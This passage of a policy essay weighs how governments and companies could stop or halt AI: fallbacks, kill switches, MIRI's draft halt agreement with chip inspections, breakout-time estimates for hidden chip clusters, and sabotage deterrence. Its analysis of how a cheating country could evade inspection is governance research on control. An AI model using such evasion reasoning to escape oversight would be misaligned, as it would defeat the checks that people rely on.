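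The AI super PACs' money seems to have bought little. As the public turned against data centres, the groups avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, warns against judging such groups by their win rates, because they put money into many races their candidates were always going to win.

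Lobbying attracts less attention from voters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. These sums do not show what the lobbying achieved or how much of it opposed regulation.

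Barnett rated AI companies' political influence as reversible, and the election gives that view some support. But voters give up very little when they reject a data centre, and they might be less willing to lose a service they use every day.

### When a pilot keeps the choice open

A company can avoid much of this dependence by trying AI on a small scale first. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys, it starts earning at once, but it cannot recover the installation cost, and its system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. If it waits, it spends nothing and can decide once it knows how good AI has become. A pilot earns nothing either, but it teaches the company how to use AI before it makes the same later decision. The pilot is better than waiting if

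expected gain in the value of the later decision > cost of the pilot.

The table gives one of Tewari's examples, in arbitrary units.

| Share of later improvement that the system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

With these numbers, the company should deploy at once if its system would capture more than about 48% of later improvement, and otherwise run a pilot. Rapid progress can be a reason to wait, because a company with a rigid system would miss most of it. Competition is a reason to deploy sooner. If delay lost the company customers worth 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 35%.

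Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, and the model leaves out the danger that matters most here, which is that a deployed system could do harm and have to be removed. In the model, AI may only disappoint the company, and the pilot keeps the later choice open because no real work depends on it. An actual pilot might serve a tenth of a company's customers, and if the company then dismissed the staff who used to serve them, it would have begun to deploy AI. To keep its choice open, the company has to leave the old process running and decide beforehand what result would end the pilot. Tewari recommends setting such a condition, as Adner and Levinthal did for research projects.

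### Keeping the cost down

In the running example, where a rollback works 66% of the time, keeping k at 10 instead of letting it rise to 50 is worth 0.3 × 0.66 × 40, or about 7.9. A decision-maker should spend no more than that on fallbacks, which are the staff, skills and older systems that can take over if the AI stops.

Organisations need to practise working without AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges them to have a plan for a shutdown, but a plan that nobody has tried may depend on people who have since left. A company could switch its AI off for one working day each quarter and measure what it can still do. It would lose about 1.6% of the AI's yearly benefit. Hospitals could practise on recorded cases instead, because a doctor who is out of practice may miss a patient's tumour during a live drill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a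 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice.

A company that can switch suppliers is protected if it loses one model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. It needs to have tested the second model on its own work, since instructions and habits that suit one model may not suit another. Being able to switch doesn't protect the company against an order that covers every supplier. It may even deepen dependence on AI in general, because in Tewari's model a company that can easily swap AI models has more reason to deploy early.

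Gradual withdrawal gives people time to adapt. OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o went better than its first, after six months in which most users had moved to newer models. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though Wu notes that it withdrew the most recent version from them four days later. Gradual withdrawal suits harms that develop slowly, but emergencies require fallbacks because a government under attack cannot wait six months.

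A halt on training new models would do little harm to most users if existing services kept running. But companies would keep adopting those models, so dependence on AI would continue to grow. The halt would also not address a dangerous model already in use.

### Why competitors neglect their fallbacks

Suppose a fallback costs a company 2 a year and reduces its loss from a forced stop from 50 to 10. The fallback is worth having for the company if the chance of a stop is above 5% a year. If it would also save the company's customers 60 in a stop, it is worth having for society at any chance above 2%. Between 2% and 5%, the company will do without a fallback that would be worth having for society.

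Competition makes this worse. A rival without a fallback saves 2 every year and can charge less. If the chance of a stop is 4% a year, the chance of none in ten years is about two in three, and by then the careful company may have lost its customers. As more companies go without fallbacks, a stop would do more damage, so officials become less likely to order one and each company has even less reason to prepare. A rule that made every company in a critical industry keep and test a fallback would remove the careless company's advantage, much as European rules do by requiring trading firms to have kill functions.

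### If people depend on AI because it is useful

People also depend on electricity, and few think they should give it up. On this view, if people would lose a lot by stopping AI, that mostly shows how much good it does, and is a reason not to stop. The gains that Cruces and colleagues list are real, and the people who benefit most are often those with the least experience or education.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats dependence as harmful in itself, but it explains only part of the loss from stopping. In the colonoscopy example, the hospital loses 10 points by switching off the AI. Four are the AI's benefit, and the other six are skill the doctors had before the AI arrived. All 10 count when the hospital decides whether to stop, because missed growths harm patients whatever the cause. But the hospital could have avoided losing the six by keeping its doctors in practice, which would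 have given up little of the AI's benefit.

If a system does a great deal of good, its operator should tolerate more minor harm before stopping it. But a large benefit does not make harm less likely, so the operator still needs a way to stop the system in case the harm outweighs the good. Stopping is easier when users have an alternative, as most GPT-4o users did because OpenAI offered them another model. If a stop covered every advanced model, users would have only what they could still do themselves.

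## Agreements between rivals to stop together

Even with a good shutdown law and working fallbacks, a country that stops AI at home may change little abroad. Britain faced this problem in September 2026. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office answered on September 11 that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*.

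### Why one country's stop may achieve little

The headline of Hale's report on the refusal quoted a blunter argument that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". *Superintelligence* means AI that is far better than people at every intellectual task.

Britain's experience is a strong argument against relying on a national ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill against developing or operating superintelligence in Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made the training illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world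 on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners usually have to sue. If Narayan is right about the data centres, Britain would give up almost nothing by passing a ban, but for the same reason the ban would prevent very little development and give Britain little to bargain with.

The argument is much weaker against an emergency power over data centres in Britain. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals from a data centre near London, officials could stop it whatever American companies did. Kelly's headline makes a fairer objection, that a kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms rely on foreign technology. The American order that shut down two models in June 2026 had already shown the danger of that reliance.

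The letter to Burnham also asked him to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Even the United States would gain little time by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country might take a couple of years. Six months may now be too long an estimate, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best public closed models when its weights came out. But companies that learn from the leader's work would probably slow down without it.

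### How inspections can replace trust

In the withdrawal game, each side got −2 if both carried on, 0 if both stopped and −6 if it stopped alone. Suppose two states face the same payoffs and agree to a halt that either may leave if the other cheats. One state thinks there is a probability c that its rival will cheat, and a probability d that inspectors would notice in time for it to resume without losing ground. If it joins, it expects

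−c × [2d + 6(1 − d)] = −c × (6 − 4d).

Staying out is worth −2, so the state should join if

c < 2 ÷ (6 − 4d).

Without inspections, a competitor should join an agreement to stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cheat is below one in three. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating in time, it can join even if it thinks that chance is as high as 83%. Good inspections also make cheating less attractive to the rival, so the actual chance of cheating should fall.

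However, the calculation depends on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated successfully. If superintelligence gave the winner permanent dominance, the loss might be 60 instead of 6. With the same inspectors, the state should then join only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 26%. Governments that expect AI to give the winner the largest advantage will therefore demand the strictest inspections.

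### Separating the switch from its use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes that governments build the means to stop AI development before they agree on whether to stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". Governments could then use it to impose a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue.

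Governments that disagree about the danger could still build a switch for halting AI together, because building it doesn't require them to decide to halt. A government might see only a 10% chance that it will ever want a halt. If a halt would then be worth 100 units more to it than carrying on, and the switch would work two times in three, having the switch is worth about 7 units. A government that is nearly certain AI is safe would value the switch less, but might still value it somewhat.

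MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a recognised AI disaster might lead to a short pause, giving governments time to arrange a long moratorium. It also warns that a catastrophe might come without that warning, so governments might need to act sooner. This is reasonable, but it isn't a measurable condition for stopping. Governments that built the switch without agreeing on such a condition could find a reason to delay each time, like the managers who kept failed research projects going.

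The switch would also reveal where each country's chips are and put foreign inspectors near them. Its main advocates say openly that they expect to use it, so a government that opposes a halt may suspect that agreeing to the switch will make a halt harder to refuse.

### What the draft agreement would require

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, wrote a full draft of an agreement led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on the number of operations in a training run.

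| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

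Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could watch the chips continuously, measure their power use and rerun declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

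The draft also bans research that would make general AI models much more capable or cheaper to train, or let people train them outside monitored data centres. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

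A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement, and each could veto any decision. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, complicates the agreement because China does not recognise it as a state. But Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues suggest another for chips.

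The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development carefully. These are suggestions for negotiators, and the draft sets no test that a country could pass on a particular date.

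### Where the likeness to START fails

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a well-known precedent for inspections between rivals. It limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two countries told each other where their weapons were, shared data from missile tests and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. They also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors would not confuse the missiles with space rockets. The draft's chip register and its advice to keep AI chips apart from other computers follow the same approach.

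During the dispute over multiple-warhead missiles around 1970, the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors at its missile sites. It later accepted inspections in a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles and again in START. If China or the United States refused to admit inspectors to data centres, it might also change its position later. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, which would be far too slow for AI.

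START inspectors mostly had to count and measure weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to tell whether chips are being used for training or inference. The chips also belong to private companies, whose customers may object to foreign inspectors near their data.

Small violations would also matter more in an AI agreement than in nuclear arms control. A country that hid ten warheads when its rival had 6,000 would have gained very little, whereas one secret training run could be decisive. Scher and colleagues draw the same contrast with the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would fail if even one were built.

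### How long a cheat would need

*Breakout time* is how long a country that decides to break the agreement would need to build a dangerous AI system. Suppose it has hidden 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train. The training run would take

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a sixth of the operations, it would take about 48 days. The table adds Scher and colleagues' judgements about how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes.

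| Hidden chips | Can governments find them? | Training time now | After a 6-fold efficiency gain | After a 36-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, they are hard to hide | 29 days | 5 days | Under a day |
| 10,000 | Probably | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 100 | Perhaps only with difficulty | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years |

Inspectors have to find a hidden site early enough for governments to respond. If finding it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out take 30 days each, the site must have too few chips to finish training within 90 days. The limit is now about 32,000 chips. It would fall to about 5,400 if training became six times more efficient, and to about 900 if it became 36 times more efficient. Inspectors can probably detect 32,000 hidden chips, but nobody knows whether they could detect 900. At the recent rate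 of progress, a 36-fold gain takes about two years, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, which would cut the 290 days to about 120. But a secret project would also need time for experiments, and its final run might fail. No one knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, either. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations leaves a wide margin if it would take 10^26, though 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit in three days.

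A country could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. A million of them could complete the run in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time might be too short if AI chips continue to exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more, but people would also lose the use of existing models. The draft instead allows slower connections between chips, remote switches to disable them and a limit on how many new ones countries make each year. Slow connections seem especially useful, because a country would have to rewire its data centres before a large run, and its rivals might notice.

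### Threats of sabotage and slower progress

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested relying on deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a country trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat is credible, no country needs to carry it out. They called this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MIRI lists possible forms of sabotage, including cyberattacks, corrupting a model's training and destroying data centres.

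Deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, which helps while rivals distrust each other. But they still have to detect each other's projects in time to act, without inspectors. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI projects would need to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. A country that protected its model weights well would weaken the deterrent.

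False alarms are also more dangerous under a strategy of sabotage than under an agreement with inspections. Suppose one large data centre in 100 contains a secret project, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of these but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent ones. Only about 15% of the data centres they suspect would contain a secret project, so a saboteur would usually be attacking an innocent one, whereas an inspector could visit and check. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under sabotage and low under a halt. The high rating is convincing, but the low one is less so because their own agreement ultimately relies on members being willing to disrupt a violator's project.

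Other recent proposals would slow development without stopping it. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. This wait would be much easier to end than a halt. But a delay of about two months that applied only to American companies could use up most of their lead over China. A long wait would therefore need Chinese agreement too, though perhaps with less intrusive inspections.

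By November 30, Burnham was calling for a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Developers would tell governments about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. AI would have to serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. People would have to be able to tell when AI was going wrong "and step in". That last requirement comes closest to preserving the ability to reverse course, but the announcement did not propose limits on training or explain who could order a stop. The compact could still help, because governments that share incident reports are more likely to agree that a warning is genuine.

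### Who would have the power, and who would lose

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That comparison favours the agreement only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence soon and manage to control it. If AI improves gradually and many companies keep selling it, the agreement would concentrate power that would otherwise be spread out.

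A European hospital, for example, might need American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run that would take a little over a week on 16 H100s. Either government could delay approval during an unrelated trade dispute. The draft lets officials presume that runs in safe fields such as medicine deserve approval. A deadline for objections and a right of appeal would also help. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful political lock-in as medium under their preferred plan, the same as for light regulation. MIRI expects the risk to be greater if one country gains a decisive lead before the halt, since that country could dictate the halt's terms.

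People would also lose the benefits of better models. Existing services and research on narrow uses such as drug discovery would continue. But a general model might have found a cure that a narrow one missed, and a cure found after development resumes would come too late for patients who die during the halt.

If better models would bring 1 unit of benefit a year, a ten-year halt would mean losing 10 units. If a catastrophe would do 500 units of harm, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by more than 2 percentage points. If a catastrophe would do only 100 units of harm, the halt would have to reduce the chance by more than 10 points. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. Most people would probably agree, but many opponents of a halt think the chance is far lower, or doubt that a halt would reduce it much.

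### Keeping it possible to resume

A halt could also make resuming development more dangerous. Suppose the world's chips increased tenfold during a two-year halt while secret research made training 36 times more efficient. The first developer to resume could do the equivalent of a training run 360 times larger than any before the halt. Without the halt, developers would have built a series of models during those two years, and people could have discovered problems in the weaker ones.

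The draft reduces this danger by restricting research and allowing limits on chip production, though secret research could still give whoever conducts it a large advantage. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually, testing the resulting models before each further increase. If they tripled the limit each time, it would rise from 10^24 to above 10^26 in five steps.

The council might never begin to relax the halt, because the draft keeps it in place unless every member agrees to relax it. If each member independently had a 70% chance of agreeing at a given review, the chance of unanimity would be 49% with two members but only 17% with five. Adding members would therefore make the halt harder to end, though it would also make the council more representative. If four votes out of five were enough, the chance would rise to 53%, but the United States and China might not join without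 a veto.

The proposed conditions for ending the halt could also be hard to meet. Researchers can learn a lot from existing models, but they may not be able to show that a method works on superintelligence without building something close to it. Officials whose jobs depend on the halt would have a reason to ask for more evidence, and researchers with the skills to resume the work would move to other fields.

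An automatic end date would prevent a halt from continuing just because nobody acted to end it. For example, a ban on large training runs might lapse after three years unless the members renewed it. But a fixed date would encourage countries to stockpile chips in the final year, and a country that wanted to race could refuse to renew. Anything that makes it easy to resume also tends to shorten breakout time (how long cheating would take). If governments destroy the chips, both cheating and resuming take years, but if they keep every data centre ready for a large training run, both could take days.

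MIRI distinguishes the Off Switch from the Halt, although its draft agreement combines them. Separating them could make the chip register, inspections and limits on stockpiling permanent, while the ban on training would need regular renewal. Governments could keep the chips in use with slow connections and pay researchers to work on safety, so that resuming would take several months. That would give inspectors time to respond if a country tried to resume early.

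In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for the council. If each leading government had a similar power, it could stop large runs everywhere while the others examined its evidence, though the governments would need to limit how often each could do this. If the members later let the ban lapse and then changed their minds, the inspectors would still be in place, so the members could stop again without spending another 120 days finding the chips.
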